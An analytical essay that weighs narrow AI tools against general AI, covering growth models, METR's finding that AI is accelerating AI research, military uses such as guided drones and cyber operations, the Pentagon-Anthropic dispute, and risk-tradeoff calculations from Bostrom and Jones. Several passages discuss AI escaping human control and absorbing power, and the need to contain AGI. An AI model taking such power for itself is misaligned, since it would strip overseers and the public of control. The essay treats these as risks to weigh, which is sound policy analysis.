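Narrow tools are designed to do one task each, leaving people to do whatever no tool covers. In the table, an economy whose narrow tools covered half the tasks would get 9% to 15% of the gain from full automation. Advocates of narrow AI say that people can do the rest of the work. The weak-link argument is consistent with this, but it implies that the speed of those people's work would limit economic growth.

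General AI may also fail to automate some tasks. If it automated 90 of the 100 tasks and narrow tools automated 50, narrow tools would deliver about a fifth of its value. If general AI automated only 60, because robots handled objects unreliably or laws required a human signature, narrow tools would deliver about 70%. So the weak-link argument counts heavily against narrow tools only if general AI would automate most of the tasks that narrow tools can't.

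Past growth gives some reason to expect a lot from narrow tools. Jones and Tonetti estimate that total factor productivity in the US private business sector would have grown 87% less from 1950 to 2023 if no further tasks had been automated in that period. By this estimate, most productivity growth came from using machines for more tasks. Nearly all of those machines were specialized, such as combine harvesters and spot-welding robots. The estimate depends on which tasks were automated and when. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool for this information, and they call the measurement "heroic".

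This history suggests that a country could keep growing for a long time by inventing one tool after another. But much of that growth would happen without AI, so it belongs in V_0, the value of a world with neither kind of AI. Narrow AI gets credit only for automating tasks that would otherwise be automated later or not at all.

### From a tenth of a point to an explosion

In 2024, Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by less than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, that 23% of those would be worth automating within ten years, and that automating them would cut their costs by about 14%. The 23% came from Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision, and the list of affected tasks came from an assessment of early 2023 language models. The estimate is therefore best read now as a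 reflection of how limited AI seemed at the time.

Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices the same year and estimated 0.7 points a year, roughly ten times his figure. Both estimates are much smaller than the forecasts of people who expect AI to do nearly all work.

Jones and Tonetti's model covers both possibilities. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites the paper's figure that output would be 4% higher by 2040. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to the blog Bayesian Investor (2026), and income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, but it shows how quickly the model's growth speeds up once machines take over the last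 tasks. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

These forecasts differ mainly in when the weak links disappear. An economy limited to narrow tools would probably look more like the slow case, since many small gaps would remain. But Jones and Tonetti did not model a law that allowed only narrow tools, and a country that put far more money into specialized tools might do better than its history suggests.

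### An early speed-up in AI research

Erdil and Barnett also predicted that AI would automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully take over research. They looked at 14 tasks that a US government survey lists for medical scientists, and judged that only six, including writing papers and grant applications, needed abstract reasoning alone. The other eight included preparing tissue samples, operating laboratory equipment and planning studies. Only one of the five most important tasks needed abstract reasoning alone.

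The labels were their own guesses, and some are now out of date. They judged that planning studies requires more than abstract reasoning, but GPT-5 has since chosen thousands of reagent mixtures for Ginkgo's robots, which is at least part of that task. Handling toxic materials and preparing samples still require physical work by people or robots.

AI research needs much less physical work, and it has sped up early. From August to October 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic and interviewed staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR's researchers guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

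The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. The benchmark tasks had clear answers, and progress on messier work may have been slower.

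If the doubling is real, AI must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it and the quality of its algorithms. If only the algorithms improved faster, they must have improved about two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Better algorithms depend on researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, and computing power does not grow faster than before, the labor input has to be multiplied by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine. Cotra thinks the figure may now be around ten, because researchers have already used up the easier ideas.

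One estimate gives some support for a large effect on researchers. Kwa (2026), also at METR, calculated in July that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He started from the company's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024, and assumed the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and the earlier evidence on software releases shows that the amount of code can be only loosely related to the amount of finished work.

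Part of the acceleration may have come from more experiments. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but companies also use computing power to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this relationship:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If research computing stayed on its usual trend, doubling the pace of software progress would take about 3.5 times the labor. If Anthropic also doubled its research computing relative to that trend, it would need only twice the labor. Tadepalli concludes that AI itself accounted for less than 50% of the acceleration, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power.

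The assessment also tests the weak-link argument. If σ is 0.5 and labor and computing are equally important, even unlimited labor could only double the pace of research if computing stayed on trend. If σ is 0.7, the limit is about five times. An acceleration of two to three times therefore fits a σ of 0.7 but is hard to reconcile with 0.5, unless extra computing explains part of it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly thinks the result rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks but leaves open whether a shortage of computing will slow progress later.

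Erdil and Barnett's prediction was about full automation, so it has not strictly failed. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". But Erdil and Barnett also expected AI to cause large-scale disruption to ordinary work before it greatly accelerated any field of research, and expected AI progress to come mainly from more computing power rather than research effort. Both expectations now look doubtful for AI research. Even close followers of the field were surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, whose model Tadepalli used, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

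Their prediction that AI companies would earn more from ordinary work than from research has held up better. Programming and office tasks bring in much of the money at Anthropic and OpenAI.

AI research may be a poor guide to other sciences. Its experiments run on computers, many of its results come with a numerical score, and AI companies know the work well enough to automate it. A medical scientist still has to wait for cells to grow. Faster AI research also has little value to the public until the resulting models do something people want. Campaigners who want to stop short of AGI would count slower AI research as a benefit of their policy.

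## Military advantage from specialized AI and from general agents

A defense ministry that expects its rivals to continue AI research could fear that slowing its own would lose it the next war, though campaigners may welcome the slowdown. How much a country would give up by staying with narrow AI depends on the military task. Steering a drone into a truck is easy to score because the drone either hits or misses. Planning a military campaign requires knowledge of language, geography, politics and much else, and there is no comparably clear way to score the result.

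| Task | What a model can learn from | Strict narrow-only law | Looser, tool-AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a drone to a chosen target | hits and misses | permits | permits |
| Shooting down missiles and drones | hits and misses | permits | permits within guaranteed limits |
| Close-range air combat | wins and losses in a simulator | permits | permits within guaranteed limits |
| Predicting when parts will fail | records of past failures | permits | permits |
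| Analyzing intelligence | no single score | permits tools for one kind of data, such as images | permits |
| Planning operations and supplies | no single score | permits single-purpose tools, such as route planners | permits advice, might restrict agents |
| Cyber operations | clear for one software flaw, unclear for a whole operation | permits single-purpose scanners | permits advice, might restrict agents |

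### Drones that finish the attack themselves

Pilots steer most small Ukrainian attack drones by radio, watching video from the drones' cameras. Russian jamming often breaks the link just before impact. With machine-vision guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and a small program on the drone tracks the target across video frames and steers toward it without the radio.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and drone makers in Ukraine and the United States. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that AI navigation raised the success rate of strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so units could use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. New operators needed between 30 minutes and a day of training. Developers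 trained small models on small datasets so that they would run on cheap chips, which is nearly the opposite of how companies build general-purpose models.

Some of the people CSIS interviewed sell these systems, and a strike could count as accurate if it landed within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) is more skeptical, quoting a Ukrainian manufacturer who said in May 2025 that the drones had trouble following moving targets. The manufacturer also said their cameras could not recognize a target 500 meters away, whereas CSIS had put the average range in combat at one kilometer. In footage from early 2024, a Russian drone locked onto an armored vehicle, then swerved and hit a pile of debris.

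Both armies also began using drones that trail an optical fiber, which jamming does not affect. AI therefore deserves less credit, because the fiber solved much of the same problem.

AI guidance has spread quickly since then. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the army wanted to raise the share to 50% in 2025, and called this "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". That seems far too high. If half of a fixed number of drones became three or four times as likely to hit, total hits would be 2 to 2.5 times as high. Axe (2026) reported in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that by July 2026 AI guidance was widespread on short-range drones and had reached longer-range ones, which were hitting supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

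A former Ukrainian defense minister says drones of all kinds now account for 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Better guidance is therefore very valuable to an army, and a strict law would still allow all of it. According to CSIS, people still decide what to attack.

### Interception, air combat and maintenance

Ukraine's commander-in-chief said in December 2026 that his forces were shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). Some Ukrainian interceptors now steer themselves on the final approach to their targets, but the 80% is an overall rate, so it doesn't show how much AI contributed.

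Automatic interception is much older than modern AI. Since about 1980, the US Navy's Phalanx gun has been able to detect, track and fire at incoming missiles without a human order for each shot. Such systems are narrow but can still be dangerous. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down one British and one American jet, killing three airmen.

In a 2020 contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, an AI pilot from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The software had perfect information about where its opponent was, which no real pilot has. In September 2023 AI flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots were on board and did not have to take over, but DARPA never published who won. The tests show that specialized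 software can fly a fighter at close range, but an air force also has to decide where to send its aircraft and whether a mission is worth the risk.

Maintenance seems an even better fit for narrow AI, since aircraft produce years of sensor data and a prediction soon proves right or wrong. Yet in 2022 the US Government Accountability Office found that the US military services had made limited progress with predictive maintenance and did not consistently track its results. A general agent might help connect old databases, but it could not make a squadron replace parts before they fail.

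### General models at the Pentagon

Project Maven shows how military AI has broadened. The Pentagon set it up in 2017 for the narrow task of identifying objects in drone footage. Commercial language models now work within Palantir's Maven software. The Pentagon also runs GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to general-purpose models for unclassified work.

Users disagree about how much this helps. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes one official who won't look at a team's work until the team has run it through AI at least once. Another said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. That official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox, although in July the platform's task force was training sailors to build agents.

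The second official's comparison implies a twelvefold difference. Although it is one person's impression, it suggests that much of the value in staff work comes from agents, which the looser law might restrict. In September 2026, most Pentagon staff had something closer to a chatbot, which that law would allow. None of these accounts measures whether the military's plans or intelligence assessments got better. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the American military confirmed using the tools and said that humans make the final decisions, but it doesn't measure such improvements either.

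### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Claude was the first leading general-purpose model on the Pentagon's classified networks. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked to use it for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A Pentagon spokesman said the department wanted neither, so the dispute was largely about who should set the limits.

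When talks failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. They also ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, including business unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The judge called the record behind these actions "slim" and ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company.

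In September, a federal appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of a parallel designation under another law, ruling 2–1 for the Pentagon, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority worried that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Anthropic says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and in October it asked the full court to rehear the case. Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* reports that 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling threatens all defense contractors. In November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) said the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

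Anthropic objected to autonomy, whereas a strict narrow-only law would restrict generality. Ukraine's guidance software would be acceptable on both counts as long as a person chooses the target. The dispute also shows that an army using general models can come to depend on one supplier for many unrelated jobs. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said relying on a single model had been a mistake. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models, so the dependence was reversible, at least where good substitutes existed.

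### Cyber operations

Evaluators have better evidence on cyber skills than on military planning, because they can check whether a model completed a test. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from around a tenth in early 2024. The length of the tasks they could finish unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. One model the institute tested could complete some tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience. Models have improved considerably since, so these results understate what they can do now.

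The same skills help defenders. In the final of a DARPA competition in August 2025, automated systems found 86% of the flaws that the organizers had planted in software and repaired 68%. The systems combined general language models with conventional analysis programs, so a strict law would have banned them in that form. Under the looser law, a passive model could still point out flaws to programmers, but the programmers would have to approve and install the repairs themselves. This could be a serious handicap against an attacker whose agents could work day and night.

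### Would a country with only narrow AI lose?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) explain why countries might feel forced to compete. No world government protects them, so they try to preserve their power relative to their rivals. AI agents could turn chips into a workforce, and a superintelligence could speed up every kind of weapons research. They write that a country with sole control of a superintelligence might overwhelm others as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

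To defeat a country that has only narrow AI, a country with general agents would need a military advantage that arrived faster than its opponent could respond and was large enough to overcome nuclear weapons. It would also have to control its own AI.

The history of electricity gives some reason to doubt that AI would bring military advantage quickly. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) examines how armed forces adopted electricity. The French army used searchlights during the siege of Paris in 1870, but by 1914 only about half of Britain's battle fleet had electrical systems for aiming and firing its guns together from one position. Armed forces did not use electricity for a wide range of purposes until the Second World War. Electricity also strengthened armies indirectly by making factories more productive.

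Russia pioneered radio jamming in combat in 1904, but its weak electrical industry kept it from taking full advantage of electrification. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe conclude that technologies like electricity favor armies backed by strong civilian industry, and they reject the view that laggards inevitably catch up.

This makes a sudden AI victory less likely, but it also gives a country reason to worry about a strict law. If general models made a rival's whole economy more productive, the rival could eventually afford more of everything, including narrow AI weapons. Armies may also adopt AI faster than they adopted electricity. Ukraine took about two years to go from ordering 10,000 AI-guided drones to using them widely, though it was fighting for survival and the software worked on drones it already had.

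A country would need a very large lead to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish an advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence intact from a "strategic monopoly", which would end it. They suggest AI might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defense good enough to stop retaliation. These are largely problems of detection and guidance, so narrow systems might solve them too. A law that allowed only narrow AI would not remove that danger, because a country could obey it and still work on the same weapons. General AI would matter more if it invented something nobody has thought of, which is hard to rule out or plan for.

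A country might also respond by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with nuclear deterrence and think the threat already exists, because data centers are fairly easy to disrupt. If they are right, a country would not need its own AGI to stop a rival from using AGI to dominate it. But it would have to detect the project in time, and attacking a data center could start a war.

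### Aguirre's reply about control

Aguirre disputes the assumption that the winner of an AI race would control its AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, he writes that uncontrolled AI would "absorb, rather than bestow, power", and that the United States and China are racing to determine which of them loses power to superintelligence first.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race of this kind. In a simplified version, the first country to deploy AGI gains V if it keeps control, and the second gains nothing. If p is the chance of losing control and D is the damage each country would then suffer, the expected results are:

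first country = (1 − p)V − pD

second country = −pD

The possible damage is the same whether a country is first or second, so it doesn't affect which position the country prefers. With V = 100, D = 1,000 and p = 20%, the first country can expect −120 and the second −200. Each would rather be first, even though both would be better off if neither deployed, since each would then get 0. A worse catastrophe would not change the 80-point advantage of going first.

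Aguirre's reply amounts to saying that p, the chance of losing control, is close to 1 for superintelligence. At p = 95%, going first is worth only 5 points, and at 100% it is worth nothing. This will not persuade a government that thinks it has an 80% chance of keeping control, so the argument depends on evidence about control that neither side has.

The race also depends on what each country expects the other to do. In the example, a country that trusted its rival to hold back would do the same, preferring 0 to −120. Tan cites a RAND model in which restraint is stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of going first, but argues that this no longer holds once a race is under way. Tan proposes sharing the winner's gains and making developers liable for damage. Liability seems difficult to apply to governments with nuclear weapons.

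Aguirre's reply is weaker for general agents that fall well short of superintelligence. Such agents, used for military planning or hacking, could give their owner an advantage without taking power for themselves, even if they sometimes made serious mistakes.

As an alternative to the race, Aguirre proposes an "Apollo project" for secure and trustworthy AI. The US government would develop security features for AI chips and ways to prove that a system has certain properties, such as a working off switch. It would also use AI to rewrite existing software so that people can verify it is secure, and invest in scientific research that uses AI.

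Engineers have already done some of this on a small scale. In the 2010s, a DARPA program put software with mathematically proven security properties on an unmanned helicopter. Expert hackers who started with access to one part of its computer could not take over the rest. Such proofs used to be extremely laborious. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system core that the program used, covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years. AI that is good at mathematics should greatly reduce this work, but the best systems for it are general models, which a strict law would forbid. Proving how a large neural network will behave is also much harder than proving that ordinary software will cut off the network's power when told to.

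### When both sides gain

Much military capability loses its value to a country when a rival acquires it too, whereas a cancer drug is worth as much to a patient in Ohio if people in Shanghai also have it. Suppose two countries each have a military strength of 100, and that narrow AI would raise a country's strength to 150 and general AI would raise it to 300. The table shows the first country's strength divided by the second's.

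| | Second country has narrow AI | Second country has general AI |
|---|---|---|
| First country has narrow AI | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| First country has general AI | 2.0 | 1.0 |

If only the first country gave up general AI, it would be half as strong as its rival. If both gave it up, neither would lose anything by this measure, and both would save the money spent on it. The formula for narrow AI's share of the value would then give zero divided by zero, because neither kind of AI adds relative strength when forces are equal.

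More capability can leave both sides worse off. If two armies each raise their drones' success rate from 15% to 75%, each will lose about five times as many vehicles to the same number of attacks.

Some military uses of AI are valuable even if rivals have the same technology. Predicting equipment failures prevents crashes, mine-clearing robots save lives, and secure software protects hospitals. Defenses against terrorists would keep their value under any agreement between governments, because terrorists would not be party to it. It also matters who gains. People who want Ukraine to repel the invasion will not judge better drones by a neutral total in which Russia's gains cancel out Ukraine's.

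Countries have sometimes agreed to limit weapons. In 1922 the leading naval powers agreed to restrict their battleships, which were expensive and easy to count, and the limits lasted until the mid-1930s. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge program to make them. Such programs are hard to detect because a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine plant. AI may be closer to biological weapons than to battleships, because a data center looks the same from outside whether it is training a weather model or a general agent. The security features Aguirre wants on chips could help inspectors tell the difference, but governments would have to agree to install them and to let a rival check.

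## Weighing the benefits forgone against the risk removed

Even if governments could inspect each other's data centers, they would still have to decide whether giving up general AI is worth it. The fourth premise of the case for narrow AI is that the risk avoided outweighs the benefits lost. Simple algebra gives the level of risk below which this is false.

### The break-even risk

Let W be the value of today's world and B the value that general AI would add if it went well. Narrow tools would add sB, where s is their share of the value. Let p be the chance that general AI destroys everything, and r the chance of an equally bad catastrophe under a narrow-only policy. If a destroyed world is worth nothing, the expected values are:

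general AI = (1 − p)(W + B)

narrow AI only = (1 − r)(W + sB)

General AI is the better choice only if:

p < 1 − (1 − r)(W + sB) ÷ (W + B)

Suppose W and B are both 1, so general AI would double the value of the world, and the narrow path is perfectly safe. If narrow tools deliver 80% of the benefits, the choice is between a certain 1.8 and a gamble on 2, and the gamble makes sense only if the risk is below 10%. If they deliver 50% of the benefits, the limit is 25%. The table also covers a much larger benefit, B = 34.

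| Narrow tools' share of the value | Highest acceptable p if B = 1 | Highest acceptable p if B = 34 | The same, with a 5% risk on the narrow path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 97% | 97% |
| 50% | 25% | 49% | 51% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% | 23% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 9.6% |

When r is zero, the limit equals (1 − s) × B ÷ (W + B). A larger benefit raises the limit because today's world becomes a smaller part of what is at stake, but the limit never exceeds 1 − s. So if narrow tools would deliver 80% of a paradise, a 25% risk of losing everything is too high to accept for the remaining 20%.

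If B = 1 and the narrow path carries no risk, someone who puts p at 2% should prefer narrow tools only if s, the share of the value they deliver, is above 96%. At 10%, the threshold is 80%. Someone who puts p at 75% should refuse general AI even if narrow tools deliver nothing. So the safer someone thinks general AI is, the more narrow tools must deliver to be the better choice. That share also varies by field. It seems high for breast screening and flood forecasts and lower for economic growth, and nobody knows what it is for ending aging.

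### A 97% risk of extinction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to AI risk, has made the best-known recent calculation in favor of accepting a large risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people now alive. He gives the average person 40 more years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the median age. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which implies an average of 1,400 more years. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it at once raises life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below 97% is acceptable. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

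In the break-even formula, this is the case where B is 34 times W and s is zero. Bostrom's basic comparison assumes that a world that never builds superintelligence gets no extra years from lesser AI. If narrow tools raised the 40 years to 50, the limit would still be 96%, because ten years is little compared with 1,360. If they slowed aging enough to give people 700 years, the limit would fall to 50%. The 97% figure therefore depends on whether only superintelligence can defeat aging, and there is hardly any evidence about that.

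Narrow tools matter more if general AI's medical benefits are modest. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also considers the case where people have only 60 years left to live with AGI, compared with 40 without it, perhaps because aging proves too hard to treat. The highest acceptable risk is then 33% (1 − 40/60). If narrow tools had already raised the 40 years to 50, it would be about 17% (1 − 50/60).

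### How long to wait

Bostrom then drops the choice between now and never, and supposes that safety research lowers the risk while people wait. Another year's wait is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than it costs in deaths, counting only those deaths that a successful launch would have prevented. His formula is:

best wait = (1/k) × ln[p₀(m₀ + k) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the initial risk, k is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50% and falls at the same rate, the best wait is 9.4 years. Very fast safety progress shortens the wait because the work is soon done, and very slow progress can shorten it because waiting reduces the risk so little. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year,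 the best choice under the model is to launch immediately, with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

The model probably exaggerates the harm of a short wait. It sets m₀ at 2.5% a year, which gives the right average remaining life of 40 years but has too many people dying early. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. The rate will rise as the people now alive grow older, but for the next decade or two, 1% is closer than 2.5%. The table shows the difference this makes when the risk falls by 10% a year.

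| Yearly death rate before launch | Best wait from a 20% risk | Best wait from a 50% risk | Risk remaining at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's figure) | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 1% (closer to the actual rate) | 8.6 years | 17.3 years | 8% |
| 0.5% (if narrow tools halved that) | 15.6 years | 24.3 years | 4% |

If medicine improves before AGI arrives, people lose less by waiting for it, as the last row shows. Bostrom makes this point too, and says that the medical breakthrough could come from AI short of AGI. He writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, launching AGI 50 years from now might make sense, because most people could expect to live that long. Success with narrow tools would strengthen the case for relying on them longer.

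He doubts this will happen quickly, since new treatments need trials and time to reach the whole world. In his more detailed models, even a sudden fall in mortality to the post-AGI level lengthens the best pause only moderately. One reason is that these models discount future years by 3% annually, so people still want a better life sooner even when they are in little danger of dying.

In those models, the best time to pause also differs from the one Aguirre wants. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then and by 70% a year for the first few months afterward. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause after AGI arrives lasts 1.3 years. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A narrow-only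 policy would stop development before AGI and so forgo that burst of progress. But pausing after AGI exists requires its developers to contain it and resist using it while rivals catch up.

### Future generations and consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström found the conclusion of Bostrom's paper abhorrent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom leaves out everyone not yet born, although Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade people to care about the far future. Bostrom says that he is taking only one perspective, but Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" and holds him responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first.

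Giving future people some weight greatly lowers the highest acceptable risk. Suppose humanity would otherwise continue for 10,000 years at a steady population, which adds 10,000 years of future life for each person now alive, and that future people would be equally well off whether general AI arrives now or later. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to 12% (1 − 10,040/11,400). With a future of 100,000 years, it is about 1%.

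Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised similar objections when Bostrom posted it online. Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Another commenter wrote that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality.

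Bostrom answered that he doesn't claim the perspective is correct. He said it might be one component of a more complex moral view, and he thinks it useful to work out what each component implies. He also argued that governments behave more as if they valued current citizens than as if they valued all possible future people equally. The commenter replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. That seems right. Even a modest concern for the future is enough to reject very high risks, as the calculation above shows.

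Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before developers build superintelligence, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. When a commenter raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that a patient decides whether to have surgery, but an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the decision.

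A ban on superintelligence also imposes a risk of death on people who might reject it, so asking for consent would not give everyone a choice. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain. In a worldwide vote, the healthy could therefore outvote the dying and choose narrow AI. Those who lost could still hope for a later cure, but nobody could reverse a choice to build superintelligence if it went badly.

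### Why cures count for more than riches

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction faster growth could justify. (A journal published a later version as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).) He supposes that AI makes people 10% richer each year but carries a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. A 1% risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI. As they get richer, they value their lives more relative to additional consumption, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

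When that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money fades. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of happiness, people should run the AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer and run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the benefit fades faster, as economists commonly assume, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they would be 57% richer and would have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, they should not start in either case. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

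In his second model, the risk comes all at once when people adopt AI. Without AI, the economy grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. If the benefit of extra money fades at the faster rate and AI raises growth to 10%, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Infinite wealth would raise it only to 7.1%, because there is a limit to how happy money can make anyone. But if AI brings 10% growth and also halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk is 29%, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra money does.

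This makes medicine crucial to the comparison with narrow AI. If we assume in Jones's model that narrow tools could halve the death rate without general AI, general AI's only remaining advantage is in growth, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 29% to about 4%. If narrow tools achieved half of that reduction in deaths, the limit would be about 18%. On these assumptions, narrow tools could provide most of the benefit that would justify a large gamble, even if they contributed little to growth.

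Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower all these limits. He also leaves out the possibility that delay would make AI safer. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) includes this possibility, and in the corrected code he released in 2025, a pause is worthwhile in some cases.

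Similar reasoning gives a rough dollar value for removing risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person. Growing half a percentage point more slowly for 20 years would cost roughly the same over that period. So a narrow-only policy that slowed growth this much would be worth adopting if it removed about one percentage point of risk, even ignoring future generations. The cost would be higher if the economy never caught up.

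### Does waiting keep the option open?

In her 2023 essay "The costs of caution", the journalist Kelsey Piper argued for slowing AI development and described the benefits this would delay. About 150,000 people die every day, and five million children under five die each year. She expected AI that could do all of a scientist's work to provide hundreds of millions of digital researchers, compared with tens of thousands of human ones today. A cure for cancer that might otherwise come in 2200 could then arrive within years. Her grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best chance of living much longer. She still favored going slowly because humanity could not recover from the worst outcome.

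Aguirre's case for waiting until AGI is safe relies on his claim in *Keep the Future Human* that "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". If general AI could prevent every death, a ten-year wait would mean about 620 million avoidable deaths at current rates, or 7.6% of people now alive. "Almost everyone" is a reasonable description for a wait of that length, though not for people in their nineties. It would be wrong for a fifty-year wait, unless narrow tools greatly extended life in the meantime.

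The case for waiting also depends on AI becoming safer and the ban holding. Suppose AGI would carry a 20% risk today and a 5% risk in ten years. Someone now alive has an 80% chance of reaching a good future with AGI if developers launch it now, and an 88% chance if they wait (92.4% × 95%). Suppose also that a secret project would rush to build AGI if the ban failed, with a 30% risk. Waiting is then better only if the ban has less than about a one-in-three chance of failing. If ten years of research lowered the risk only to 15%, a person now alive would do slightly better with an immediate launch, even if the ban were certain to hold.

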